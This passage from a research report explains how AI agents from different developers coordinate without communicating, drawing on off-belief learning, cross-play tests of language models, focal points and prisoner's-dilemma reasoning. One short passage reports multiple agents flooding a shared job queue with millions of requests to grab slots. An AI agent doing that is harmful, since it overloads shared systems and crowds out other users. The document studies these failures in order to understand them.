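Treutlein and colleagues fixed this by giving every designer the same tie-breaking function, which scores the candidate policies so that everyone picks the same one. They proved that this is optimal for the problem as Hu and colleagues had set it, but argued that the problem itself should change. Their tie-breaker was a neural network with fixed random weights, which is as arbitrary as agreeing on a lever. They suggested that designers be allowed to share only high-level ideas for a learning rule, not code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. In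 the two-round game, a shared preference for simple plans would favor repeating, which seems much closer to what two sensible strangers would do.

### How off-belief learning avoids reading too much into a signal

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses a different source of trouble, the inferences an agent draws from its partner's past actions. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret those actions as if the partner had chosen them at random, while still planning on the assumption that both players will act well from now on. A random player's hint that a card is green shows only that the card is green, so the agent learns to use only the literal content of what it sees. The researchers call this *grounded* play.

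Cat and Dog, the game in which Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 misread each other's light signal, comes from this work. Besides using the light or paying 5 to remove the wall, the first player can quit, which ends the game with a joint payoff of 1. The second player can decline to guess for a payoff of 0.5. Off-belief learning reaches its answer in a few steps:

1. The second player sees the light and treats it as a random act, so it still thinks that a cat and a dog are equally likely. Guessing would pay 0 on average, so it declines and takes 0.5.
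2. The first player can foresee this, so it expects 0.5 from using the light and 1 from quitting.
3. If the first player removes the wall, the second player sees the animal and guesses correctly, which pays 10 − 5 = 5. The first player removes the wall.

Ten agents trained separately in this way all removed the wall and earned 5 when paired with one another. Ten self-play agents all learned to use the light, but about half took "on" to mean a cat and the rest a dog, so their pairings earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 otherwise.

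A simpler idea is to train an agent to play well against a partner that always acts at random. That agent quits immediately, because removing the wall is pointless if the partner will then guess at random. Off-belief learning avoids this by treating only past actions as random.

However, grounded play ignores what a partner's choices reveal. If a good player passes up an obviously useful move, it is probably acting on some information, and an agent that treats that choice as random cannot learn from it. Designers can recover some of this information by repeating the training. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level 1 agent, a level 3 agent as those of a level 2 agent, and so on. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) cites an earlier measure of conventions in these agents, which rose at every level, as expected.

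In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' level 1 agents did almost as well with agents they had never met as with their training partners, scoring 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play. Level 4 agents scored 24.10 and 23.76. Other-play on the same kind of network scored 24.14 in self-play but 21.77 in cross-play. When paired with an agent that imitated human players, the level 4 agents scored 16.76 and the other-play agents 8.55. Hu and colleagues did not have to tell the program about any symmetries.

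Off-belief learning has trouble when players move at the same time, because there is no past action to interpret. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as if they came in a fixed order, hidden from the players. This gives each player a definite policy, but it does not lead them to choose the odd lever, as other-play does. The player who "moves second" assumes that its partner pulled one of the ten levers at random. It expects 0.1 from any lever that pays 1 and only 0.09 from the other, so it picks one of the nine, and two strangers again match only one time in nine.

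Off-belief agents also cannot build a new convention during play. People who play several rounds together often do. If "on" meant a cat last time, they assume it probably means a cat this time. An agent that treats all past actions as coming from a fixed lower-level player does not make this inference, so it keeps taking a safe option after a better one has become available. Hayler and colleagues call this *under-coordination* and think it is better than relying on a convention that the partner may not share.

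### Language models in the Cat and Dog game

Most current agents run on language models, which nobody trained with other-play or off-belief learning. These models can read the rules of a game and reason about the partner, so they might find the safe answer without such training. Hayler and colleagues tested this with prompts that explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it.

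Whether to use the light comes down to one probability. If the partner reads the signal correctly with probability $p$ and always guesses, the average payoff from signaling is

$$10p-10(1-p)=20p-10$$

The expected payoff of signaling exceeds the safe payoff of 5 only when $p$ is above 0.75. If the partner is equally likely to use either convention, $p$ is 0.5 and the expected payoff of signaling is 0.

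Even a fairly popular convention would not make the light worth using. Suppose that 80% of agents take "on" to mean a cat, and that each agent signals and reads by its own convention. Two random agents then share a convention 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$), and their average score is 3.6. A population of signalers would do better than one that always removed the wall only if the share exceeded about 85%.

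In cross-play between different models, average scores fell well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean a cat, which worked with another copy of itself but often failed with other companies' models. In the failed episode with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently preferable, but it used the light anyway to avoid losing 5 points. GPT-5.2 read the light the opposite way and never considered declining to guess.

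Hayler and colleagues also gave each model the same situation 100 times to see what it tended to do. As first player, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and a Ministral model turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so even a partner that knew their habits could not tell from the light which animal it was. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall, and as second player they declined to guess when they saw only a light.

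Small changes in the description shifted these tendencies, though the payoffs stayed the same. When the signal was a light that turned red or blue instead of on or off, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo did so less often. Qwen3-14B also became more likely to quit, and translating the game into German strengthened that tendency. Two companies whose agents work in different languages could therefore see different behavior from the same model.

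A model with one natural reading of the light should do well if it knows that its partner is a copy, because it can signal by that reading and earn 10. But most models did worse when told this. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall around 50% of the time when they saw a dog, down from over 95%. The models became more confident that they shared a convention with their partner, but they had no consistent convention.

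More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Hayler and colleagues found that when these smaller models reasoned for longer, they were more likely to imagine a convention that their partner would also adopt.

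Larger, newer models improved with more effort, but their starting points were very different. The table shows the share of trials in which each model removed the wall as first player.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a more capable model than GPT-5.2 but found the safe answer far less often. Google's models showed the opposite pattern. In a later set of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro as first player earned exactly 5 with each of four partners, which is the payoff for removing the wall, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the light. With only five games per pairing, this is thin evidence, but some developers may solve Cat and Dog by accident while others do not.

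Showing the models worked examples from three other coordination games may have helped a little. The average score between different models rose from about 2.9 to 4.8, but Hayler and colleagues say they ran too few games to tell whether the examples made a difference. They propose a short set of written principles that all developers would give their agents.

### Nine small games

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on nine small games, including Cat and Dog. A *text agent* reads the situation and chooses one action at a time. A *code agent* reads the rules once and writes a program that plays both roles. A company might use a model this way to write the driving policy for its vehicles. For code agents, self-play means running the two halves of one program together. Cross-play combines halves of different programs, which can be written separately by the same model or by different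 models.

The table shows average scores for code agents from five models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model wrote six programs per game. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Game | What the players must do | One program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal which animal is there | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
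| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar signaling game for ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | Do the same without seeing which signal a button sends | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | Match actions to hidden cards, with one best convention | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Do the same with two equally good conventions | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it | −185 | −86 | −147 |
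| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with a one-agent gap | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column that meet at a paying cell | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, with the numbering shuffled for each player | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

In most rows, the score is lower when the partner comes from a different model. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, players have ten rounds to learn each other's signals and could earn 50 by revealing the answer every time, yet programs from different models averaged about half that. In Brittle Bridge and Permuted Levers, cross-play scores were higher than self-play scores, but many of those programs did poorly even with their intended partner, and some models wrote programs that collapsed their own bridge.

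A developer's own tests can be more misleading than the averages suggest. In Cat and Dog, Gemini's programs scored a perfect 10 both in self-play and with each other, so even testing separate programs together would have revealed no problem. With other models' programs, they averaged −1.63. Claude's programs scored 9.17 in self-play but −7.50 with one another, because they often chose opposite conventions.

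Many of the programs relied on ordering. A common rule put cat before dog and "on" before "off," so "on" meant a cat. Other programs treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which made "off" the signal for a cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Text agents seemed to reason more sensibly, though the two kinds of agent are not directly comparable. For cost reasons, the researchers ran only GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast as text agents in all nine environments, each paired with a copy of itself. They counted a game as a coordination failure if its score fell to a very low threshold. GPT-5.2 failed in 9% to 22% of games in seven environments and 2% in the other two. Grok failed in 53% of its Cat and Dog games.

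They also tested text agents from different models on a reduced version of Hanabi with three colors and three numbers. The agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that a conventional learning method reaches. Most failures came from mismatched assumptions about hints. For example, some agents assumed a hint always marks a card worth playing, but their partners gave hints without meaning that.

Hayler and colleagues argue that doing well on such games is necessary, though not sufficient, for coordinating reliably in the real world. "Necessary" may be too strong, since real agents often have a law, a message or past experience to go on. The games isolate what happens when agents have none of these. They are less informative about why an agent fails, and the researchers acknowledge that it may reason poorly about its partner or never notice that no convention exists.

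Language models had one advantage over agents that learn a game by trial and error, because they understand what words and pictures commonly mean. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to indicate a target card in the other's hand. Sometimes no card shares a feature with the target, so the best hint is the card that rules out the alternatives. Text agents from different companies did about as well as people at this game. Code agents did badly because their programs sorted the cards or counted positions instead of comparing what was on them.

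Shared associations also explain the unexpected result for Tiny Hanabi Fixed. Its two good conventions have equal payoffs, so by the logic of the lever game, strangers should take a safe option worth 8. Most of the programs instead paired actions A and C with cards 1 and 2, in that order, and averaged 9.53. In the original Tiny Hanabi, however, the best convention pairs A with 2 and C with 1. Some programs chose that convention while others used the alphabetical pairing, and the average fell to 6.48.

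The researchers built another lever game to bring out this conflict. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the rest, and a different lever had a big red arrow pointing to it. Two strangers could have coordinated on either lever, because each stood out. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid 1.01, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six of its runs.

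## Focal points and the effects of similarity

A *focal point* is an option that people converge on because it stands out, rather than because it offers a larger reward. The lever with the red arrow offered no larger reward than its neighbors, but a player could expect a stranger to notice it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his games, two people each choose heads or tails and win a prize if they choose the same side. The prize is the same for either side, but *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) notes that people do well at this game by choosing heads. It also gives the example of two people who must find each other in Paris without having arranged a place, and who can both go to the Eiffel Tower.

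### Why payoffs cannot pick out a focal point

Suppose two agents each name a whole number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 win, and all 100 are equilibria with the same payoff. As with the nine levers that paid 1, any argument from payoffs for choosing 50 would work just as well for 37. Yet *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often converge on 1, 50 or 100.

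Aharon and colleagues use four cues that Sarit Kraus, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Maier Fenster described in 2000. One question that Aharon and colleagues gave to language models, a choice among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, contains all four cues.

| Cue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The only option with some property | 1979, the only prime number |
| Uniqueness complement | The only option without some property | 2000, the only year that does not start with 19 |
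| Centrality | The middle of the range | 1980 |
| Extremeness | The largest or smallest option | 1978 or 2000 |

The cues point to four different years, so knowing them is not enough to pick one. People in Nottingham who had to guess a partner's choice mostly said 2000. Many language models chose 1979 because it is prime, a property few people would notice.

A focal point therefore depends on the agents as well as on the options. If one agent finds 2000 by far the most striking year and the other finds 1979 more striking, they have no common focal point, however sure each is. Aharon and colleagues describe a weaker condition that is still enough. Both agents group options that seem alike, and both find exactly one option that is alone in its group. The 0.9 lever met this condition.

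### The coordination index

Experimenters measure agreement with the *coordination index*, the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option:

$$CI=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of players, $m$ is the number of options and $n_j$ is the number of players who chose option $j$. Suppose ten agents face five options, and six choose the first while four choose the second. The index is (6×5 + 4×3)/(10×9) = 42/90, or about 0.47. Multiplying by the number of options gives a *normalized* index of 2.33. With five options, the normalized index averages 1 when agents choose at random and reaches 5 when they all choose the same option.

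The index can hide the failure that matters here, which is agents from different companies failing to match. If the six agents came from one company and the four from another, every pair from the same company would match and every mixed pair would fail, but the index would still be 0.47.

### Models and people in Amsterdam and Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own set of 14 multiple-choice questions. Players answered under three instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner would choose, or coordinate with a partner. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders.

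The main comparison pooled seven models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. When simply told to pick, the models agreed more than people did, because people followed their own tastes and gave more varied answers. The models' lead shrank under the other two instructions. They remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly did better on the Nottingham ones.

The models' failures in the Nottingham study mostly involved things that people know about other people. When asked to choose among five times of the week, people converged on Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Another question offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People told to coordinate chose money and reached a normalized index of 4.33. The models leaned toward chocolate and reached 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they reached when told just to pick. When the options were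 four US states and Ontario, people favored Florida, while the models tended to choose the first option.

More reasoning did not clearly help. Aharon and colleagues could vary the amount of reasoning only in OpenAI's two GPT-oss models, so this finding covers only one developer's models. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long rationales and then chose the first option in the list. The order varied between runs, so the first option was not always the same.

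A prompt about human culture helped much more. It told the model that it was in Nottingham or Amsterdam and should choose as a person from there would. With this prompt, the pooled models matched or surpassed people in both cities, and on the question about times of the week their index reached 4.74 when they were coordinating. Listing the four cues in the prompt had little effect overall, as did asking for the option most unlike the others.

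The second of those prompts, which told models to look for the odd one out, did change their answer to the Ontario question, and they nearly always chose Ontario. When guessing a partner's choice, they scored 4.75, against 2.77 for people. Such models would match one another very well but seldom match a person who says Florida. Aharon and colleagues also combined answers from people and GPT-oss-120B in one sample. In Nottingham, this mixed sample scored 0.87 lower than people alone under the instruction to coordinate, and 0.49 lower with the culture prompt.

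The culture prompt is also less useful to agents from different developers than one would expect from the scores. In the experiment, every model received the prompt, which named the same city each time. Two companies would have to choose such a prompt independently or agree on one.

Pooling models from a single family raised agreement. The table shows average normalized scores for models given no special prompt. Each family's score pools the answers of several large models from one company (Meta for Llama, Alibaba for Qwen).

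| Questions and instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues write that people in Nottingham still beat single model families when guessing or coordinating. In these averages, people beat only Qwen, only when coordinating, and by a very small margin.

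### A focal point when interests partly conflict

In the Bargaining Table game, each player would like more points for itself. Two players have home squares on a nine-by-nine board that also holds several disks, each worth points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disk to one player or the other. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

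On one board, Blue's home is near the left edge, Yellow's is near the right, and five disks are worth a total of 12 points. Any division that both players choose is an equilibrium, because a player who switches their choice on a disk only creates a dispute. There are 32 such divisions. Giving each disk to the nearer player is an obvious focal point, and it gives each player 6 points. If both players claim every disk, each loses 2.4 points.

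Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss models with choices that students had made in an earlier study, and GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a program that follows the nearest-player rule. Across all the boards, two people together earned about 51 points, while a person and a GPT-oss model earned about 61. A person and the nearest-player program earned 66 or 76, depending on which side the program played. A program that claimed every disk earned more for itself than the model did (37 points versus 29 when playing Blue), but left the person with −11. Two such programs would together lose about 42 points. Following the focal point works well for the pair, but a player still has an incentive to claim every disk when the other side is likely to yield.

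### When similarity helps and when it harms

Two agents that think alike will tend to find the same option striking. This helps if they need to match, and causes trouble if they need to differ. (Whether similarity also gives agents a reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is a separate question.)

Ballestero and colleagues measured both effects by giving 16 language models and 301 people 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a color. Some subjects could give any valid answer, some were rewarded for matching a partner's answer, and some for giving a different one. The table shows how often two answers matched.

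| Partners | Any answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |

When told to match, the models did more than repeat their usual answers. They answered 1 in 78.8% of cases, compared with 5.8% when asked for any positive number. They also understood the third task, since their written reasoning often discussed choosing something obscure. But copies tend to produce the same obscure answer. When told to differ, copies of Google's Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time.

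*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination*, a 2026 paper on robot teams, gives a simple example of the problem, in which two robots start midway between two charging bays and each needs its own bay. If the robots are identical and nothing in their behavior is random, they make the same decision at the same moment and both go to the same bay. If each robot tossed a coin, they would choose different bays half the time.

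With more to divide, coin tosses do not get identical agents very far. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, gave two agents eight targets and ten steps in which to take them all. In one version, two agents that pick the same target collide and get nothing, so they must keep choosing different ones. Identical agents with nothing to tell them apart do best by choosing at random among the targets that remain. Their chance of clearing the board in the minimum four steps is then

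$$\frac{7}{8}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.27$$

As with the taxis' license plates, a label can solve the problem only if the agents share a way of using it. Yuan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told each agent to work out a division of labor from the scene and take the part that fits its role. With this prompt and the models' randomness switched off, agents with identical descriptions succeeded in 0.7% of episodes. Naming them "A0" and "A1" raised this to 92.7%, and "Leader" and "Follower" raised it to 100%. With a plain prompt, agents named Leader and Follower completed no episodes in one of the three test scenarios.

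Another version of the task requires both agents to pick the same target at the same time. Similarity helps here, but small differences in what the agents see can make them fail. With a plain prompt, the pairs succeeded 97% of the time at matching and 41% at dividing the targets. When Yuan and colleagues showed one agent the list of targets in reverse order, success at dividing rose to 95% and success at matching fell to zero, because each agent went for the target at the top of its own list.

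Stronger models may be better at choosing differently from their copies when a game rewards it. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games against copies of themselves, and told each model that its partner was the same model. Several small open models did well in games that reward matching but came close to the worst possible result in games that reward differing. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two commercial models tested, beat the equilibrium benchmark in nearly all the games.

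### Claude agents making the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes effects of similarity in larger groups. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code library) named "mvp-game-loop." Even if the other 12 all chose different names, two agents picked at random would have chosen the same name 35% of the time. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission."

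In a more damaging case, agents submitted jobs to a system that could process only a limited number. They had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

Anthropic attributes the flooded queue to agents making similar decisions. Similarity probably made the flood more sudden, but it may not have been the main cause. An agent that asks more often than its rivals presumably gets more slots, so even agents with different habits could end up competing to ask more often. Anthropic reports no comparison with a mixed group, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

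These findings are all based on Claude models. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different histories and not all be Claude models. It still expects them to act more alike than people would in the same situation.

### Partial similarity between makers

Agents from different developers match each other's choices less often than copies of the same model do, but more often than people do. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different models agreed 52% of the time when told to match, compared with 72% for copies and 31% for people. Some of the pairs of different models came from the same company, so the rate for models from rival companies may be a little lower. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones could be more or less alike.

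How similar two models are also depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues paired Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B with Google's Gemma 4 26B under the plain prompt. The mixed pair succeeded at dividing targets 53% of the time, compared with 41% for two Qwens and 49% for two Gemmas, and its lead over the Gemmas is small enough to be due to chance. If different training had made the two models choose differently, the mixed pair should have done much better than the others. At matching, it succeeded 99% of the time. On this task the two companies' models were almost as alike as copies, whereas in Cat and Dog, models from different makers often interpreted the same light in opposite ways.

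A developer that tests its agent only against copies of that agent will therefore tend to expect too much success when agents must make the same choice and too many clashes when they must make different ones.

Telling an agent more about its partner may not help much. When Ballestero and colleagues told models that their partner was an exact copy, agreement moved in the right direction for each task, but only by about two percentage points. In Cat and Dog, the same information made most models do worse.

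When agents must choose differently, a developer can make its agent choose at random so that its similarity to the other agent doesn't matter. With $n$ options, an agent that gives each an equal chance will differ from its partner with probability $(n-1)/n$, or 90% for ten options, whatever the partner does. If the 30 Claude agents had each added four random digits to the branch name, the chance that at least two names would clash would have been about 4%.

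Language models are bad at choosing randomly unless something forces them to. Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random. Copies of the same model still picked the same answer 12% of the time, while different models did so only 3% of the time. An agent that can call a random-number generator would do better.

Random choice is much less useful on a narrow street, where there are only two options, and almost useless for matching among many options. To match, an agent has to rely on something its partner will also notice. Position in a list is unreliable because agents from different companies may see the list in different orders. Wording is also risky because it can compete with payoffs, as it did in the game with the red arrow.

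### Asking who should go

Agents that must take different actions can sometimes turn the problem into one of matching. The two taxis, for example, would succeed if both gave the same answer to the question "Which of us goes first?"

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this idea with simulated robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. The robots exchanged one ranked list of goals at the start, so the test was not entirely without communication. When two or more robots wanted the same goal, each used its own copy of the same language model to decide which robot should have it. If all the copies chose the same robot, that robot took the goal and the others moved on to their next choices.

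In one example, two robots both want goal G. The first is 3 steps from G and 5 from the alternative, H, while the second is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If the first robot takes G, the team finishes in 8 steps. If the second takes it, the team finishes in 5. Both copies should therefore give G to the second robot, even though the first is closer to it.

The experiment produced 8,511 conflicts. Five of the seven models agreed on the first attempt in more than 90% of them, including the two Gemma 4 models, which agreed in 96.6% and 99.0%. The two Llama models agreed in 71% and 61%. With every model, teams also finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule that gave the goal to the lowest-numbered robot, even though that rule makes agreement automatic. With the Gemma models, teams finished within about 0.6 steps of the best possible assignment.

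The models came from several companies, but each team used copies of just one, so the experiment does not show how a mixed team would do. A mixed team might still coordinate well, because usually one answer was better for the whole team and every robot had the distances needed to find it. Two models with different habits could then agree by both calculating correctly, which is a more reliable basis for agreement than a shared preference for certain branch names.

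The taxis' makers have a harder problem, because they do not share a goal and no one has specified what their vehicles should compare. If the Waymo would have to reverse 10 meters and the Zoox 50, the shorter reversal could serve as a focal point, so the Waymo would back up. But Waymo's engineers might have decided that whichever vehicle entered the street first should go first. Both rules are sensible, but if the Zoox followed the distance rule and the Waymo had entered first, each vehicle could end up waiting for the other to reverse.

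## The prisoner's dilemma between strangers

Once two taxis settle who goes first, neither gains by changing its choice. The two agents sharing a server face a harder problem, a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by running its jobs at full speed whatever the other does. Holding back counts as cooperating, and running at full speed counts as defecting. The table shows the payoffs, with agent A's first.

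| | B holds back | B runs at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A runs at full speed** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes a common reading of the puzzle as a conflict between individual and group rationality. People who each pursue their own interest may all end up worse off than people who don't. People often get around this by meeting repeatedly or by making promises that a court will enforce. Agents A and B come from different companies, meet once and can't talk, so A must rely on what it can infer about B's choice.

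### What A can infer about B

Suppose A knows the payoffs but doesn't know how B chooses, or whether B's choice is connected with its own. A can then safely reject a move only if that move's best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of another move. Holding back gives A either 3 or 0, and running at full speed gives it 5 or 1. Since 3 is more than 1 and 5 is more than 0, A can't safely reject either move.

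Learning that B also rejects such moves doesn't help A, because B has none to reject. It would help in other games. If B's job crashed whenever B held back, so that B got at most 0 from holding back and at least 1 from full speed, A could ignore the first column of the table and choose based on the second.

The usual argument for defecting is a case analysis. If B holds back, A gets 5 by running at full speed and 3 by holding back. If B runs at full speed, A gets 1 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. Full speed is better for A in both cases, so A should choose it whatever B does.

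That argument compares A's two moves while keeping B's move fixed, and whether A may do this depends on how the two choices are connected. Let $q_C$ be the probability that B holds back if A holds back, and $q_D$ the probability that B holds back if A runs at full speed. A's average payoffs are

$$E(\text{hold back})=3q_C \qquad\qquad E(\text{full speed})=5q_D+(1-q_D)=1+4q_D$$

If the choices are independent, the two probabilities are the same number $q$, and full speed has the higher average by $1+q$, whatever $q$ is. If B always makes the same move as A, then $q_C$ is 1 and $q_D$ is 0, so holding back averages 3 and full speed averages 1. If B matches A's move with the same probability whichever move A makes, holding back has the higher average when that probability is above 5/7, or about 71%. The case analysis therefore has to assume that the choices are independent, which does not follow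 from B's being rational.

### Judging the procedure instead of the move

*Cooperation Without Communication* examines several assumptions about independence and applies rationality to whole decision procedures as well as to single actions. A decision procedure takes a description of the game and the agent's place in it, and returns a move. *Common rationality* is the assumption that all the agents in an encounter use the same decision procedure.

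On the server, common rationality reverses the result. The game looks the same from A's side and from B's, so a shared procedure that doesn't randomize must give both agents the same move. Each agent gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if neither does, so a procedure that holds back is better for both. Randomizing wouldn't improve on it, because if both agents hold back with probability $p$, each averages $1+3p-p^2$, which is highest at $p=1$.

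The assumption also helps when nobody is tempted to exploit the others. Hofstadter (1985), a cognitive scientist, describes a puzzle invented by his friend Bob Wolf. Twenty former classmates sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who refrained get nothing. Everyone does best when nobody pushes, so nobody has a reason to push if the rest refrain.

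Even so, it isn't enough for each player to know that the others are rational, because a rational player might either push or refrain. Pushing brings $100 for certain, while refraining brings either $1,000 or nothing. Refraining has the higher average only if the chance that all 19 others refrain is above 10%. If they decide independently, each must refrain with a probability above about 89%. Hofstadter describes how a small worry can grow when you suspect that one person may waver, notice that you are now wavering yourself, and conclude that everyone must be. He calls this *reverberant doubt* and thinks that quick reasoners might fall into it sooner than slow ones. Players who all knew that they shared a procedure would not have this worry, since they would either all push or all refrain.

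Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. He argued that if you know you are a typical member of a group, you should choose as though the others will make the same choice, because they will have reasoned the same way. He did not think that one person's choice changes another's. *Hofstadter's Superrationality* reproduces a passage in which he calls the argument "a statement of faith that reasoning is universal" among rational thinkers.

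The weak part of this argument is the assumption that the other agent will reach the same conclusion. Wolf, a mathematician who specialized in logic, wanted to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and to push the button in his own puzzle, and said it would make no difference to him if the other players were all logicians. He and Hofstadter argued at length, and neither persuaded the other. If two friends who know each other's arguments can't agree on what is rational, A has little ground for assuming that B, which a rival company built, must agree with it.

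### Lewis and the thousand dollars

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) restates the dilemma to make the disagreement easier to see. You and another prisoner are in separate rooms, and each of you may take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. Each of you receives $1 million if the other leaves their box. Taking your box makes you $1,000 richer than leaving it, whatever the other prisoner does. But you get $1 million each if you both leave your boxes, and only $1,000 each if you both take them.

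Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from the philosophy of decision, has a single chooser. That person may also take a visible $1,000, and will find $1 million in an opaque box only if a reliable predictor has foreseen that they would leave the thousand. Lewis gets from there to the prisoners in a few steps:

1. The timing of the prediction is unimportant. It could even come after the choice, provided that the choice has no effect on it.
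2. Nobody has to make a prediction. The million could depend on any process whose result would be good evidence of what the chooser does.
3. One such process is to put a replica of the chooser in the same situation and see what the replica does.
4. Another person in the same situation is a replica of sorts, though usually a poor one. The chooser then gets the million only if that other person leaves their thousand, which is the prisoners' situation.

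A poor replica is good enough. Let $r$ be the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Leaving the thousand has the higher average payoff if the replica matches the chooser more often than

$$\frac{1+r}{2}$$

of the time, which is 50.05% here. The server's payoffs set a far higher bar, 71%, because there is less to gain from mutual cooperation relative to the temptation. Lewis also points out that the likeness doesn't have to come from both prisoners being rational, since two people can share the same irrational habits. Two language models with overlapping training data could be alike in that way too. Some philosophers dispute that the two puzzles are always the same, because what the choosers know can differ between them.

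*Evidential decision theory* judges an action by what the agent should expect to happen given that it takes that action. It recommends leaving the thousand if the other prisoner is similar enough. *Causal decision theory*, which Lewis held, considers only what the action causes. Lewis would take the thousand even if he were certain that both prisoners would choose alike. By the time he chooses, nothing he does can change whether he gets the million, so leaving the thousand costs him a thousand dollars.

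The usual reply to Lewis is that people who leave the thousand in Newcomb's problem can expect to end up richer. Similarly, two copies of an agent that cooperates get 3 each on the server, while two copies of an agent that defects, as Lewis recommends, get 1 each. A causal decision theorist can answer that either cooperating copy would have got 5 if it alone had switched. But if the copies are deterministic and have the same input, neither can switch alone. Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should take account of that when it chooses, and neither side has an argument the other must accept.

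The disagreement hardly matters when a single company writes both agents. Its choice of program causes both moves, so under causal decision theory too, it should write agents that hold back with their own copies. When two companies write one agent each, the companies themselves face a prisoner's dilemma. A company that writes a cooperative agent doesn't cause its rival to write one, and if the rival doesn't, the first company's agent gets 0.

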